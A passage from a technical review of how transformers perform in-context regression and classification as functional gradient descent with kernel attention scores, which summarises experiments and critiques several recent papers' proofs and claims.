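Limiting the number of layers also protects against noise, without a decay term. After L layers, the network fits a fraction $1-(1-r\lambda)^L$ of the label component with eigenvalue λ, while the Bayes predictor for noisy labels fits λ/(λ + σ²). Both fractions are close to one for large eigenvalues and zero for small ones. With σ² = 0.5 and r = 0.2, two layers predict 0.553 on the parabola points, close to the ideal 0.558. However, the best stopping point depends on the labels. For labels of 1 and −1, two layers fit 72% of the component, while the Bayes predictor fits 82%.

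*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping with ridge regression for linear least squares, using gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. When both methods use their best settings, the expected error of early stopping is at most 1.22 times that of ridge regression, averaged over a prior that treats all directions alike. Kernel regression is linear regression on features, so the comparison also holds for kernels with a finite number of features, but the proof doesn't cover a transformer that takes a few large steps. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that stopping early helps when the ridge penalty is below its best value, but not when the penalty is already at that value. With noise-free labels the best penalty is zero, so having too few layers can only increase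 the error.

Trained networks show signs of the same trade-off. In *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on Gaussian process tasks with label noise of standard deviation 0.05. They varied the noise at test time and compared each model with exact kernel ridge regression, keeping the regression's penalty at the training value. The transformer had a larger error than kernel ridge regression when the labels were nearly clean, but a smaller error when they were very noisy. Yan and colleagues suggest that limited depth acts as additional regularisation, which would explain both results, but they did not test this by varying the trained model's depth.

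Longer contexts need more layers, because the kernel matrix gains small eigenvalues as examples accumulate. For a Gaussian kernel and a fixed noise level, Kang and colleagues prove that a depth proportional to the number of examples n is sufficient, and Yan and colleagues derive a sufficient depth that grows slightly faster. Both results apply to particular constructions, and a trained network might need fewer layers. As predicted, the models of Yan and colleagues came close to exact kernel ridge regression in earlier layers for short contexts than for long ones.

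### Four score functions on three kinds of labels

To test whether matching matters in practice, Cheng and colleagues generated labels from three processes, with linear, ReLU and exponential kernels, and trained transformers with linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention scores on each. The five-dimensional inputs were drawn from the unit sphere and then stretched by a linear map that the key and query matrices can undo. One set of experiments used three-layer transformers with 2 to 14 examples in context. The other, for ReLU and exponential labels only, used 1 to 8 layers with either 6 or 14 examples. They averaged each result over three runs and used the Bayes predictor's loss as the baseline.

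| Label kernel | Setting | Most accurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 layers | Linear |
| ReLU | 3 layers, and deeper models with 6 or 14 examples | ReLU |
| Exponential | 3 layers, 6 or more examples | Softmax |
| Exponential | 5 or more layers, 6 examples | Exponential |
| Exponential | 6 or more layers, 14 examples | Softmax and exponential nearly equal |

The matching score function always gave the lowest loss among the non-softmax options. Part of this result follows from algebra, regardless of training. On the unit sphere, labels generated with the exponential kernel have variance e ≈ 2.72. The part of the function that stays the same when x changes sign accounts for cosh(1) ≈ 1.54 of that variance. A linear transformer can't capture any of this part because its prediction changes sign with the query, so its loss stays above 1.54 however many layers or examples it has.

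When the labels are linear, five noise-free examples in general position determine the function of five variables, so the Bayes loss is 0.6 with two examples, 0.2 with four and zero from five onwards. Linear scores do better than exponential scores here, although both can represent the function, because they restrict the prediction to linear functions. Descent in the RKHS of the exponential scores also allows constant and curved functions, and needs further examples to rule them out.

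In the simulations, training could also change the part of the value matrix that moves the inputs from layer to layer, so the results do not test the construction in Proposition 2 in isolation. Cheng and colleagues note that this freedom might let a score function that differs from the label kernel still reach the Bayes predictor. In their runs with few layers, this did not happen often enough to change the ranking.

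### Why softmax wins with few layers

The exception is softmax on exponential labels. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax transformers run an algorithm that needs fewer steps than functional gradient descent but makes poorer use of a small number of examples. The evidence for the two parts of this conjecture differs.

The loss of accuracy with few examples follows from the normalisation. Let s(x) be the sum of the kernel values between x and all the examples, by which softmax divides its scores, and let D be the diagonal matrix of these sums at the example inputs. Repeating the Neumann argument for softmax layers with fixed inputs gives the limit

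$$\hat y_\infty=\frac{1}{s(x_q)}\;k_q^{\top}\mathbf K^{-1}D\,y .$$

Softmax multiplies each label by the sum at its own input, applies the Bayes formula, and divides by the sum at the query. If all the sums are equal, these factors cancel and the prediction is optimal. The sums are nearly equal when many examples are spread evenly over a sphere, because every point has similar surroundings, but they can differ greatly when there are few examples.

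With a single example, softmax gives that example weight 1 whatever the query. The limit is then y_1 everywhere, and no choice of weights in this restricted architecture can make the prediction depend on the query. On the unit sphere, the Bayes predictor multiplies y_1 by exp(⟨x_1, x_q⟩ − 1), so it predicts only 0.37 y_1 when the query is perpendicular to the example. This fits the simulations, where exponential scores overtook softmax at sufficient depth with 6 examples but nearly tied with it with 14.

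Noise changes the comparison. Softmax layers converge to the exact noisy Bayes predictor if they also apply the decay term of Kang and colleagues, divided by the same sum s(x), because the normalising factor then drops out of the equation that the final prediction must satisfy. Standard softmax attention doesn't pass s(x) to the rest of the network, but Yan and colleagues show that a transformer can recover it by adding a dummy token at the origin, working out the normalisation from the attention weights, and using feed-forward layers to approximate the remaining arithmetic.

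The evidence that normalisation reduces the number of steps is weaker. Dividing by s(x) keeps one step size stable at every context length, and the effect is visible in trained models. Kang and colleagues trained 32-layer models on contexts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on 40 to 200. The unnormalised model's errors rose sharply outside the training range, while the normalised model remained stable. But a stable step size need not mean fast convergence at a given context length. When Yan and colleagues compared the normalised and plain iterations as numerical solvers for a Gaussian kernel, both needed similar numbers of steps to reach the same accuracy.

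That comparison doesn't settle the conjecture. A numerical solver's step size can be set for each prompt, whereas a transformer applies one learned step size to all of them, which normalisation then adjusts to each prompt. This adjustment may help a three-layer network more than it helps a solver with many iterations. Cheng and colleagues also used an exponential kernel and noise-free labels, a setting in which a few layers leave a large error with either method. A direct test would be to divide the exponential layers' step size by a suitable sum for the whole prompt and see whether the advantage of softmax disappears.

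### The unexplained gap for ReLU labels

ReLU scores gave the best results on ReLU labels, but with 14 examples their loss stayed well above the Bayes loss, and more layers did not appear to close the gap. Proposition 2 doesn't apply here, because ReLU is not a valid kernel in five dimensions. To generate labels, Cheng and colleagues computed the matrix of ReLU values for all n + 1 inputs, replaced its negative eigenvalues with their absolute values, and used the result as the covariance of the labels.

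They suggest that a single attention head can't easily perform the eigenvalue flip that the Bayes predictor requires. This is plausible because ReLU layers enlarge the residual in any direction with a negative eigenvalue, as they did for the eight points on the circle. More fundamentally, an attention score depends on two inputs, but after the flip the covariance of two labels can depend on every input in the prompt, including the query. Moving the query may therefore change the joint distribution of the example labels. In that case the labels are not values of one random function, so the usual account of inferring a hidden function from examples doesn't apply.

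The size of the context also fits this explanation. Adding a point to such a symmetric matrix can lower its smallest eigenvalue but never raise it, so negative eigenvalues are at least as common with 14 examples as with 6. Cheng and colleagues did not test the explanation, for example by training only on prompts whose ReLU matrix has no negative eigenvalues. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from the score function and how much from the way they built the labels.

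### Heads that add their kernels

A layer with several attention heads sums their outputs. Cheng and colleagues use this in Proposition 3 to build new kernels from old ones. Suppose head s has a kernel K^s as its score function and uses the matrix G^s for both keys and queries. If all heads have the same step size r, the label row of column j changes by

$$-r\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_{s=1}^{H}K^{s}(G^{s}x_i,\,G^{s}x_j)\Big]s_i ,$$

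where s_i is the label entry of column i. The bracket is a sum of kernels, which is again a kernel, because the double sums that define the condition add up and each is nonnegative. The layer therefore takes one functional gradient step in the RKHS of the combined kernel. If the labels come from a Gaussian process with that kernel, the proof of Proposition 2 applies unchanged and the prediction converges to the Bayes predictor.

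Adding two kernels corresponds to adding two independent random functions. One head can model a linear trend in some coordinates while another models a smooth curve in the rest, with the matrices G^s selecting the coordinates. The step size in each head sets the weight of its kernel. Cheng and colleagues also mention multiplying kernels to build complex ones, but Proposition 3 covers only sums. Parallel heads add their outputs, so the score function of a single head would have to compute the product.

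The experiment compared a transformer with one linear and one exponential head to transformers with a single head of either type, using 14 examples. The two-head model did as well as the linear model on linear labels and as well as the exponential model on exponential labels. The third set of labels had a kernel that was half linear, in the first two coordinates, and half exponential, in the other three. On these labels the two-head model beat both single-head models, as the proposition predicts, because neither kernel alone matches the labels.

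Cheng and colleagues retrained the weights for each of the three datasets, according to their note on the experiment, so each trained network had seen many tasks from exactly the distribution on which it was tested. This undercuts their description of the result as near-optimal prediction without prior knowledge of the data distribution. The architecture does not need to suit the data in advance, because training on linear tasks can reduce the step size of the exponential head to zero, and training on exponential tasks can do the same to the linear head.

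With fixed weights, the same two heads would run the same compromise algorithm on every prompt. For a prompt with a single one-dimensional example, (1, 1), and the query 0, the Bayes prediction is 0 for linear tasks and 1/e ≈ 0.37 for exponential tasks. Two heads with equal step sizes converge to 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, which is wrong for both. Retraining fixes this by changing the step sizes, but a model given both kinds of task must respond to the examples in the prompt.

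No setting of the weights in this architecture can choose optimally among algorithms within a prompt. When the training tasks are a mixture of linear and exponential ones, the Bayes predictor averages the two kernels' predictions and gives more weight to the kernel that better explains the labels. These averaging weights depend nonlinearly on the labels, but the transformer's output is linear in the labels, so choosing optimally requires components that Proposition 3 doesn't supply. Kang and colleagues propose one group of heads for each candidate kernel and a separate module to compute the averaging weights, but they leave the construction of that module to future work.

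## Extending the construction to class labels, sequences and operators

In regression, a layer can update each residual y_i − f(x_i) by subtraction, because the residual falls by exactly as much as the prediction rises. This no longer works when labels are categories, such as the tokens a language model predicts. Text also arrives in order, so a prompt column cannot use the columns after it. Researchers have adapted the construction to both cases, and to tasks whose inputs and outputs are functions.

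### The gradient for class labels

Suppose each label is one of C classes. The function f(x) now returns C scores, one per class, and each score is a function in the RKHS of K. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_c(x). Write Y_i for the one-hot label of example i, a vector with 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct classes:

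$$L(f)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{f_c(x_i)}-f_{y_i}(x_i)\Big].$$

Adding a small multiple t of another function g changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}L(f+tg)\Big|_{t=0}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(p_c(x_i)-Y_{ic}\big)\,g_c(x_i).$$

The reproducing property again replaces g_c(x_i) with ⟨g_c, K(·, x_i)⟩, and a gradient step becomes

$$f_{\text{next}}(x)=f(x)+r\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-\operatorname{softmax}(f(x_i))\big)\,K(x_i,x).$$

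This update differs from the regression update only in its residual, which is now nonlinear in f. Suppose class A has one example at x = 1 and class B has one at x = −1, with the exponential kernel and r = 0.3. At f = 0 both classes have probability ½, so the class-A residual at x = 1 is 0.5. The first step raises the A score there by 0.353 and lowers the B score by the same amount. The probability of A becomes 0.669, so the residual becomes 0.331. A regression layer would subtract the change in the score from the residual and store 0.147, so its next step would be less than half the correct size.

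If the kernel matrix is invertible, the descent also has no finite end point. Some function in the RKHS gives every example's label a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the loss can always fall further and the scores keep growing. Too many layers therefore make the prediction overconfident, which doesn't happen in noise-free regression.

### Cross-attention supplies the softmax

Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, compute the new residual with a second kind of attention layer. They give each class a learned embedding vector w_c and use ⟨w_c, f(x)⟩ as its score. The residual is then

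$$w_{y_i}-\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c(x_i)\,w_c ,$$

the embedding of the true class minus the average embedding under the current probabilities. One-hot embeddings give back the earlier formula.

Each column stores the input, the embedding of its label, the current average embedding and the current value of f. In a self-attention layer with two heads, one head uses the kernel scores K(x_i, x_j) to add the gradient step to f. The other erases the old average, using scores so sharp that each column attends only to itself. A cross-attention layer then computes the new average. Its queries are f(x_i), and its keys and values are the class embeddings, so its softmax weights equal the class probabilities p_c(x_i).

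The erasing head is exact only in the limit of infinitely sharp scores. It can also fail with unnormalised Gaussian scores if two examples share an input, because each column then subtracts the average twice. Softmax scores avoid this by splitting the weight between the two columns.

The original 2017 transformer also alternated self-attention with cross-attention, but it applied cross-attention to an encoded input text. Most current language models have no cross-attention. A feed-forward layer could approximate what cross-attention calculates in this construction, since the average embedding depends only on the value of f in its own column.

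Wang and colleagues tested the construction on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each prompt held ten photographs from each of five classes, and the query was another photograph from one of the five. A pretrained image network, VGG, turned every photograph into a 512-dimensional input. Training used 2,048 prompts from 900 classes, and the test used 2,048 from 100 other classes. The baseline, linear probing, trains a new linear classifier for every test prompt. The transformer was slightly less accurate than this baseline with one block and matched it almost exactly with two or three, without any change to the transformer's weights.

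The 2024 version of the paper used an easier test, with three classes and thirty examples per prompt. A single layer classified 91% of the queries correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. Linear and softmax attention scores did equally well, even though the linear version had only one trained parameter, the step size. The VGG features therefore seem to make the classes almost linearly separable. The construction works on real images, but these tests give little evidence that it needs a nonlinear kernel.

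Linear scores did worse on synthetic data with a strongly nonlinear f. Wang and colleagues also trained transformers on this data without constraining the form of their weights. These matched the accuracy of the constructed models, but with two blocks they needed more than 25,000 training prompts, compared with fewer than 5,000 when the construction fixed the form of the weights. With two-dimensional inputs, the unconstrained weights of a single layer showed the constructed pattern. The scores depended only on the inputs, through a matrix close to a multiple of the identity, and the value matrix acted only on the labels.

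The paper also proves that the constructed weights are a stationary point of the training loss if the input distribution is rotationally symmetric and the cross-attention layer already computes the exact average. The paper's inference that a trained model will run functional gradient descent is too strong, because the loss may have other stationary points.

A language experiment is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained single-layer models on children's stories, with text positions as inputs and tokens as labels, so the attention weights depended only on position. GPT-4o graded 200 story endings from each model. The constructed model scored below an ordinary one-layer transformer, but scored nearly as well once a feed-forward layer was added. It used 8,000 attention parameters where the transformer used 6 million, although both models also learned about 26 million token-embedding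 parameters. Since both scored well below the real endings, the result may only mean that one layer of attention contributes little to such stories.

### One step from zero

A single layer doesn't need cross-attention. At f = 0 every class has probability 1/C, so each residual is Y_i minus the same constant for every class. The constant shifts all the query's class scores equally, and softmax ignores equal shifts. Dragutinović and colleagues use this to prove that one attention layer with kernel scores can perform one exact step on the cross-entropy loss:

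$$\hat p_q=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(r\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i\,K(x_i,x_q)\Big).$$

With softmax attention, the step size depends on the query, as in regression. For class labels, this affects the model's confidence. Suppose 24 examples of one class and 16 of another lie close to the query, all with the same kernel value. With kernel scores, the relative odds of the two classes depend only on the difference of 8, so they are the same as with 8 examples of the first class and none of the second. Softmax scores depend on the shares, which are 60% and 40% in the first case and 100% and 0% in the second, so the prediction is much less confident in the first case.

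To test this, Dragutinović and colleagues placed five class vectors at random on a sphere and labelled each input with the nearest one. Each prompt had 100 examples, 20 per class. On each prompt, a trained softmax layer gave nearly the same loss, entropy and probability of the correct class as one adaptive kernel step with the best settings. Kernel descent with a constant step was almost as accurate but had a higher loss, because one step size had to work for both crowded and sparse regions. Softmax attention with its kernel width fixed at a poor value gained little from adapting the step. Most of the accuracy therefore came from learning the width, while the adaptive step improved the calibration of the probabilities.

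In these models, the key-query product gives the kernel width. The value-output product gives a scale for the class scores, once a constant that does not affect the softmax is removed from each column. In three dimensions, the width was about 0.30 and the scale was 7.15. The formula reproduced the layer's predictions with these values, but not with moderately different ones. At this scale, the 60–40 split above gives the leading class a probability of 78%, and a unanimous neighbourhood gives 99.7%.

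In ten dimensions the interpretation was less certain. The scale was still growing when the loss curve looked flat, and a direct search put its best value near 8,000. Some runs learned a different algorithm, especially when there were few classes. In these runs, the layer gave most weight to the examples furthest from the query and subtracted their labels. Its scores fall as the inner product rises, as in exp(−⟨u, v⟩), which is not a valid kernel, so kernel gradient descent doesn't describe these runs. The outcome depended on the random seed, even with the architecture and task fixed.

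### Predicting the next state of a sequence

Sander and Peyré (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, study sequences in which each state is a function of the previous one, x_{t+1} = f(x_t). The function f changes from prompt to prompt, and each of its coordinates lies in the RKHS of K. The examples are the past transitions, and the query is the current state.

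Language models use causal attention, in which a column sees only itself and earlier columns. The label of x_s is x_{s+1}, which arrives one column later, so column s can't hold its own residual. The construction first copies the previous state into each column, using positional information, and stores the prediction u_s separately. In every later layer, one head adds the labels and another subtracts the predictions. Starting from zero, the prediction at column t changes by

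$$u_t\;\leftarrow\;u_t+\eta\Big[\sum_{s<t}K(x_s,x_t)\,(x_{s+1}-u_s)-K(x_t,x_t)\,u_t\Big].$$

The last term appears because the second head includes the column's own prediction. When the bracket reaches zero,

$$u_t=\frac{1}{K(x_t,x_t)}\sum_{s<t}K(x_s,x_t)\,(x_{s+1}-u_s).$$

If all states have length 1, this is the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure for solving linear equations one at a time. It goes through the transitions in order and changes the function as little as possible to fit each one, so earlier transitions may no longer fit exactly. With linear or exponential scores and η = 1/K(x_t, x_t), the result at position t is exact after t layers, because each position stops changing once all the earlier ones have.

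The restriction to earlier columns can make predictions less accurate. Suppose f rotates a vector in the plane by 45 degrees and the kernel is linear. Least squares would identify the rotation from the first two transitions and predict x_4 exactly. The causal method has an error of 0.71 when it predicts x_3 and 0.5 when it predicts x_4, and the error continues to be multiplied by 0.71 with each state.

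The set-up allows any f in the RKHS, but Sander and Peyré's proof that the error vanishes covers only three cases. In two of them, f is linear and preserves lengths, and the kernel is linear in one and exponential in the other. The third has an exponential kernel and a periodic sequence of unit vectors. For softmax scores, the proof takes the number of layers to infinity before the sequence length, and Sander and Peyré only conjecture what happens when both grow together. The periodic case is a weak test of learning a function, since remembering what followed the same state last time would be enough to predict the next state. Experiments suggest that the method works for other functions too.

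### Learning operators

An operator maps functions to functions. For example, it might take the temperature across a metal plate and return the temperature a second later. *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (Mishra, Patel and Tewari, 2025) extends the regression construction to continuum transformers, in which each column holds an input function a_i and an output function b_i, and linear operators replace the key, query and value matrices.

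The kernel Γ(a, a′) is now itself a linear operator. It converts an error in the output for a into a correction to the output for a′. With Γ as the score function, one layer updates the current estimate O of the unknown operator by

$$O_{\text{next}}(a)=O(a)+r\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Gamma(a_i,a)\big(b_i-O(a_i)\big).$$

This is gradient descent on squared error in an RKHS of operators. In the experiments, Γ applies a fixed smoothing to the error and scales the result by an ordinary similarity between the two input functions.

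As in ordinary regression, the prediction approaches the Bayes predictor as depth increases if the outputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance Γ. Mishra and colleagues tried to check this with constructed weights, using up to 250 layers and 50 random operators for each kernel. The loss fell with depth, and the matching kernel ended with the lowest loss. However, they built each operator as a random weighted sum of kernel functions, which does not give the outputs the covariance Γ. The experiment therefore supports matching the kernel to the task but doesn't test Bayes optimality.

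They also asked whether training recovers the constructed weights. Under symmetry assumptions on the data and the scores, they proved that the loss has a stationary point at which every key and query operator is a multiple of the same operator, Σ^{−1/2}, where Σ describes the symmetry of the inputs. Since they had no explicit formula for Σ^{−1/2}, they measured how closely the trained key and query operators aligned with each other. They fixed the form of the value operators except for a learned step size, and compared ten randomly chosen layers in each of five runs. The average cosine similarity approached 1.

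This alignment is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the weights. The similarity would also be 1 if every layer had learned the same wrong operator, such as one that discards fine detail in the inputs. Only the linear kernel is known to satisfy the theorem's assumption about the scores, but the three kernels that violate it also passed the test. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that the theorem holds more widely, but it could also mean that the test is too easy to pass.

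## Nonlinear features computed before attention: constructions and lower bounds

A transformer can also fit a curve with linear attention scores if an earlier layer has replaced the inputs with features in which the target is linear, such as x and x². Without such a layer, linear attention cannot fit a nonlinear target at any depth.

### The limit of linear attention

In *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2026) proved this limit for models that consist only of linear attention layers. For any target function and independent inputs from one distribution, the model's expected squared error is at least that of the best linear predictor chosen with knowledge of the target. Longer prompts and more layers can bring the error closer to this bound but not below it. The result covers all possible weights, including those that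 let labels affect the scores or that change the inputs between layers.

The proof depends on the mask that keeps the query from serving as a key. Write z_i for the column of example i, z_q for the query's column, Q for the product of the key and query matrices, and P for the value matrix. One layer changes the query's column to

$$z_q\;\leftarrow\;z_q+\frac1n\,P\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_iz_i^{\top}\Big)Q\,z_q .$$

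The sum contains only example columns, so the layer multiplies z_q by a matrix that depends only on the context. The example columns never receive information from the query, so the same is true of every later layer. The final prediction is therefore ⟨b, x_q⟩ for some vector b that the context determines. No such b can have a lower expected error on a fresh query than the best fixed vector. Sun and colleagues add a constant entry of 1 to each input, which makes the prediction a linear function of x_q plus a constant.

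In their main test case, the target is a quadratic function of d independent standard normal variables, and every coefficient is also drawn from a standard normal. With d = 4 there are 15 coefficients: one constant, four linear terms, four squares and six products of different variables. An affine predictor can capture the constant, the linear terms and the average value of each square. It misses the variation of each square around its average, which adds 2 to the loss, and each product, which adds 1. The loss is therefore at least 4 × 2 + 6 = 14, while a model that always predicts 0 has a loss of 23.

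Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that excluding the query from the keys makes the prediction linear in the query. If the query were a key, the sum would also contain z_q z_q^⊤, the layer would multiply the query's coordinates by one another, and the proof would fail. The proof also fails for nonlinear scores such as exp⟨x_i, x_q⟩. The theorem concerns only linear scores with a masked query, so the phrase "hard expressivity barrier for attention-only models" in the abstract by Sun and colleagues is too broad.

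The limit matters less when the target is closer to linear. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculated the error of a simplified single linear attention layer for targets of the form y = f(⟨w, x⟩) plus noise, where f is the same in every task and w changes. They expanded f in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a normal distribution. In high dimensions, the layer's error equals its error on a linear task in which the linear component of f is the signal and all the other components are extra label noise.

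For f = sin, the linear component accounts for 0.368 of a mean squared label of 0.432. The remaining 0.064 is an error floor that more examples, training prompts or training tasks cannot lower. When the context is short, this remainder also disturbs the estimate of the linear part, just as label noise would. For an even function such as cos, the linear component is zero, so the layer learns nothing from the context and its error doesn't depend on the number of examples. The derivation is partly heuristic, but simulations with sine and hyperbolic tangent targets support it.

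### Learned features under a linear attention layer

Von Oswald and colleagues introduced the remedy in 2023, in their Proposition 2. After a feed-forward network m has transformed the inputs, a linear attention layer with suitable weights takes a gradient step on

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|W\,m(x_i)-y_i\|^2 ,$$

starting from W = 0. Within a prompt only W changes, and only implicitly, because the features m are part of the trained weights. The prediction is again a sum over the examples, now weighted by m(x_i)^⊤m(x_q). This is a kernel, so the layer performs functional gradient descent in a space that the feed-forward network determines.

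The two parabola points (1, 1) and (−1, 1), on which plain linear attention always predicts 0, show the effect. With the features (1, x, x²), the kernel is 1 + uv + u²v². A single layer that adds up the examples with step size 1/4 predicts

$$\tfrac14\big[(1+x+x^2)+(1-x+x^2)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x^2 ,$$

which fits both points exactly. It differs from the parabola elsewhere because two examples can't determine how much of the label comes from the constant and how much from x².

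Von Oswald and colleagues trained a feed-forward network and a linear attention layer together on sine-wave regression. As a control, they trained the same architecture with the attention weights fixed at the gradient-descent construction, so training had to produce features suited to one gradient step. Both models reached the same loss, and their predictions were similar before and after the attention layer.

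This agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement von Oswald and colleagues found for linear targets, where the trained weight matrices themselves matched the construction. Here they compared only the predictions and their slopes with respect to the query. The feed-forward network also acts on whole columns, so it can transform the labels as well as the inputs, whereas learned features in ordinary regression transform only the inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues left deeper combinations of feed-forward and attention layers to future work.

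### Products of coordinates in one block

Sun and colleagues specify the features exactly. Their bilinear feed-forward layer applies two matrices to each column and multiplies the results entry by entry:

$$z\;\leftarrow\;z+(W_0z)\odot(W_1z).$$

The bilinear layer is a simplified form of the gated linear unit, a feed-forward layer that is standard in modern transformers. Its matrices W_0 and W_1 don't act on the label. Each column starts with a 1, the d coordinates of the input and some blank entries. To write x₁x₂ into a blank entry, one row of W_0 selects x₁ and the matching row of W_1 selects x₂. For a square, the two rows form x₁ − 1 and x₁ + 1, whose product is x₁² − 1. Subtracting 1 makes the feature uncorrelated with all the others when the inputs are standard normal.

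The linear attention layer then takes one gradient step on the features, after dividing each by its mean square, which is 2 for the squares and 1 for the rest. Adding up the feature products gives the kernel of this step:

$$K(u,v)=1+\langle u,v\rangle+\tfrac12\big(\langle u,v\rangle^2-\|u\|^2-\|v\|^2+d\big).$$

An attention layer with K as its score function would make the same prediction directly from the original inputs. The two designs run the same algorithm and differ only in where the network performs the multiplication.

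For a block with room for all the features, Sun and colleagues give a loss of ((d + 2)(d + 1) + d)/(2n), which is 17/n for d = 4. The dependence on n is correct, but the constant is much too small. With a finite context, the loss comes from random variation in the average of y_i times the features of x_i. The proof should use the covariance of this product but uses the square of its mean. In the simplest case, y = wx with one standard normal input, the same method estimates the slope as w times the average of the x_i². The variance of this estimate is 2w²/n, but using the squared mean gives w²/n.

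The error grows with the number of features. For the quadratic task, the correct loss is

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb E\big[y^2K(x,x)\big]-\mathbb E\big[y^2\big]\Big),$$

which for d = 4 is (897 − 23)/n = 874/n. With 200 examples this is 4.4, where the published formula gives 0.085. Reducing the step size by the best common factor lowers it only to about 3.7. One gradient step on the right features is therefore much better than linear attention alone, with its floor of 14, but still far from the exact solution, which 15 noise-free examples would determine. Sun and colleagues simulated their constructed weights and found that the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. That check confirms the rate but doesn't test the constant.

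A block that is too narrow has a minimum error that more examples can't reduce. The attention layer uses only the features it receives, so the limit for linear attention applies again, with the features in place of the inputs. Suppose the target is a sum of m uncorrelated features of mean square 1, with independent standard normal coefficients. Each feature that the block can't represent then adds at least 1 to the error, so a block with k < m entries for features has an error of at least m − k, whatever feed-forward layer it uses.

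For the quadratic task with d = 4 and 12 entries, Sun and colleagues conclude that a single block has a loss of at least 15 − 12 = 3. The true lower bound is about 2.3, because the original terms of the quadratic are correlated. A block can leave out the constant and keep the uncentred squares, since a multiple of x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² approximates the constant 1 with a mean squared error of 1/3. Leaving out two products as well adds another 2 to the loss. The bilinear layer can produce these 12 features by turning the constant entry into x₁², so the loss can fall below 3 when the context is long enough.

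Sun and colleagues also studied which weights are optimal. They first fixed the attention weights and showed that, for long contexts, the best bilinear layer must generate all the quadratic features, up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. They then fixed the features and showed that the best attention weights approach the inverse of the feature covariance at a rate of 1/√n. These results do not show that training both layers together by gradient descent would find these weights. The freedom to change coordinates also makes the weights harder to interpret. A trained layer could compute 15 mixtures of the features and perform just as well, even if no row of its matrices corresponded to a recognisable product.

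### Spreading the features over several blocks

The number of quadratic features grows with the square of d, so a single block soon becomes impractically wide. Sun and colleagues avoid this by computing only some of the features at a time. Their deeper construction needs 2d + 1 entries in each column besides the label. For d = 4, that is 9 entries (the constant, the four coordinates and four blank entries) instead of 15.

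The first feed-forward layer fills the four blank entries with x₁ times each coordinate, that is, x₁², x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₁x₄. The attention layer then takes a gradient step on the coefficients of the constant, the linear terms and these four products, leaving all other coefficients unchanged. The next feed-forward layer adds (x₂ − x₁) times each coordinate to the same four entries, which turns them into x₂ times each coordinate, and attention takes another step. After four blocks, the steps have covered every product and the cycle can repeat. This is called block-coordinate descent because each step adjusts only one group of coefficients.

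The network can overwrite its features because later steps need only the residuals in the label row. In kernel terms, block ℓ takes a functional gradient step with its own kernel,

$$K_\ell(u,v)=1+\langle u,v\rangle+u_\ell v_\ell\langle u,v\rangle .$$

Over one cycle, these kernels sum to d + d⟨u, v⟩ + ⟨u, v⟩². When the steps are small, a cycle of d narrow blocks therefore has about the same effect as one step with a full quadratic kernel, but uses less width and more depth.

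Feed-forward layers can multiply existing features by another coordinate, so the same 2d + 1 entries are enough for polynomials of any degree p, but higher degrees require many more blocks. One pass over all the features takes up to $p\binom{d+p-2}{p-1}$ blocks, which is 30 for cubic functions of four variables, and the descent may need several passes to converge.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of depth on quadratic targets with three and four variables. They trained bilinear transformers with two, four and six blocks on prompts of 200 examples. Each model had 12 entries besides the label, enough for the 10 features of three variables but not for the 15 features of four. A six-layer linear transformer, used as the baseline, performed much worse than all the bilinear models. The theorem already implied this gap, since no linear transformer can get below a loss of 9 with three variables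 or 14 with four.

The loss fell substantially as the number of blocks increased. With four variables, the deeper models learned the quadratic function even though no single block could hold all its features. Adding blocks also helped with three variables, where one block could hold all the features. This is consistent with the observation that a single gradient step leaves a large error.

Models trained on longer prompts did better on long test prompts but deteriorated quickly on prompts shorter than those in training. Exact least squares would have no error at any of these lengths, because ten noise-free examples determine a quadratic function of three variables. The dependence on training length suggests that the models learned a fixed number of steps tuned to a particular context length, although Sun and colleagues did not compare the trained weights with their construction.

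Sun and colleagues examined the role of features computed in earlier layers, using a cubic target in four variables. The target had 10 of the 35 possible terms: the constant, the four linear terms, three products of two variables, and the triple products x₁x₂x₃ and x₂x₃x₄. The transformers had 10 layers, alternating between feed-forward and attention, and the prompts contained 150 examples. In the dense version, each feed-forward layer could use features from previous layers. In the sparse version, they fixed some of the feed-forward weights at zero so that every layer could multiply only the original coordinates.

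The dense model had a much lower loss. The sparse model still improved with more examples because it could learn the quadratic part of the target. If its attention layers leave the inputs unchanged, as in the construction, it cannot form the two triple products, which together contribute 2 to its loss.

Sun and colleagues take the difference as support for their account of how features build up across layers. It shows that the trained models needed to multiply features they had already computed, but any algorithm that assembles triple products step by step would fail in the same way under the sparse weights. The ablation is therefore not specific evidence for block-coordinate descent. The dense model also had only five blocks, so it can't have made the general construction's 30-block pass. Its columns had 10 blank entries and the target needed only five nonlinear features, so it had room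 for all five at once.

### Features that attention builds itself

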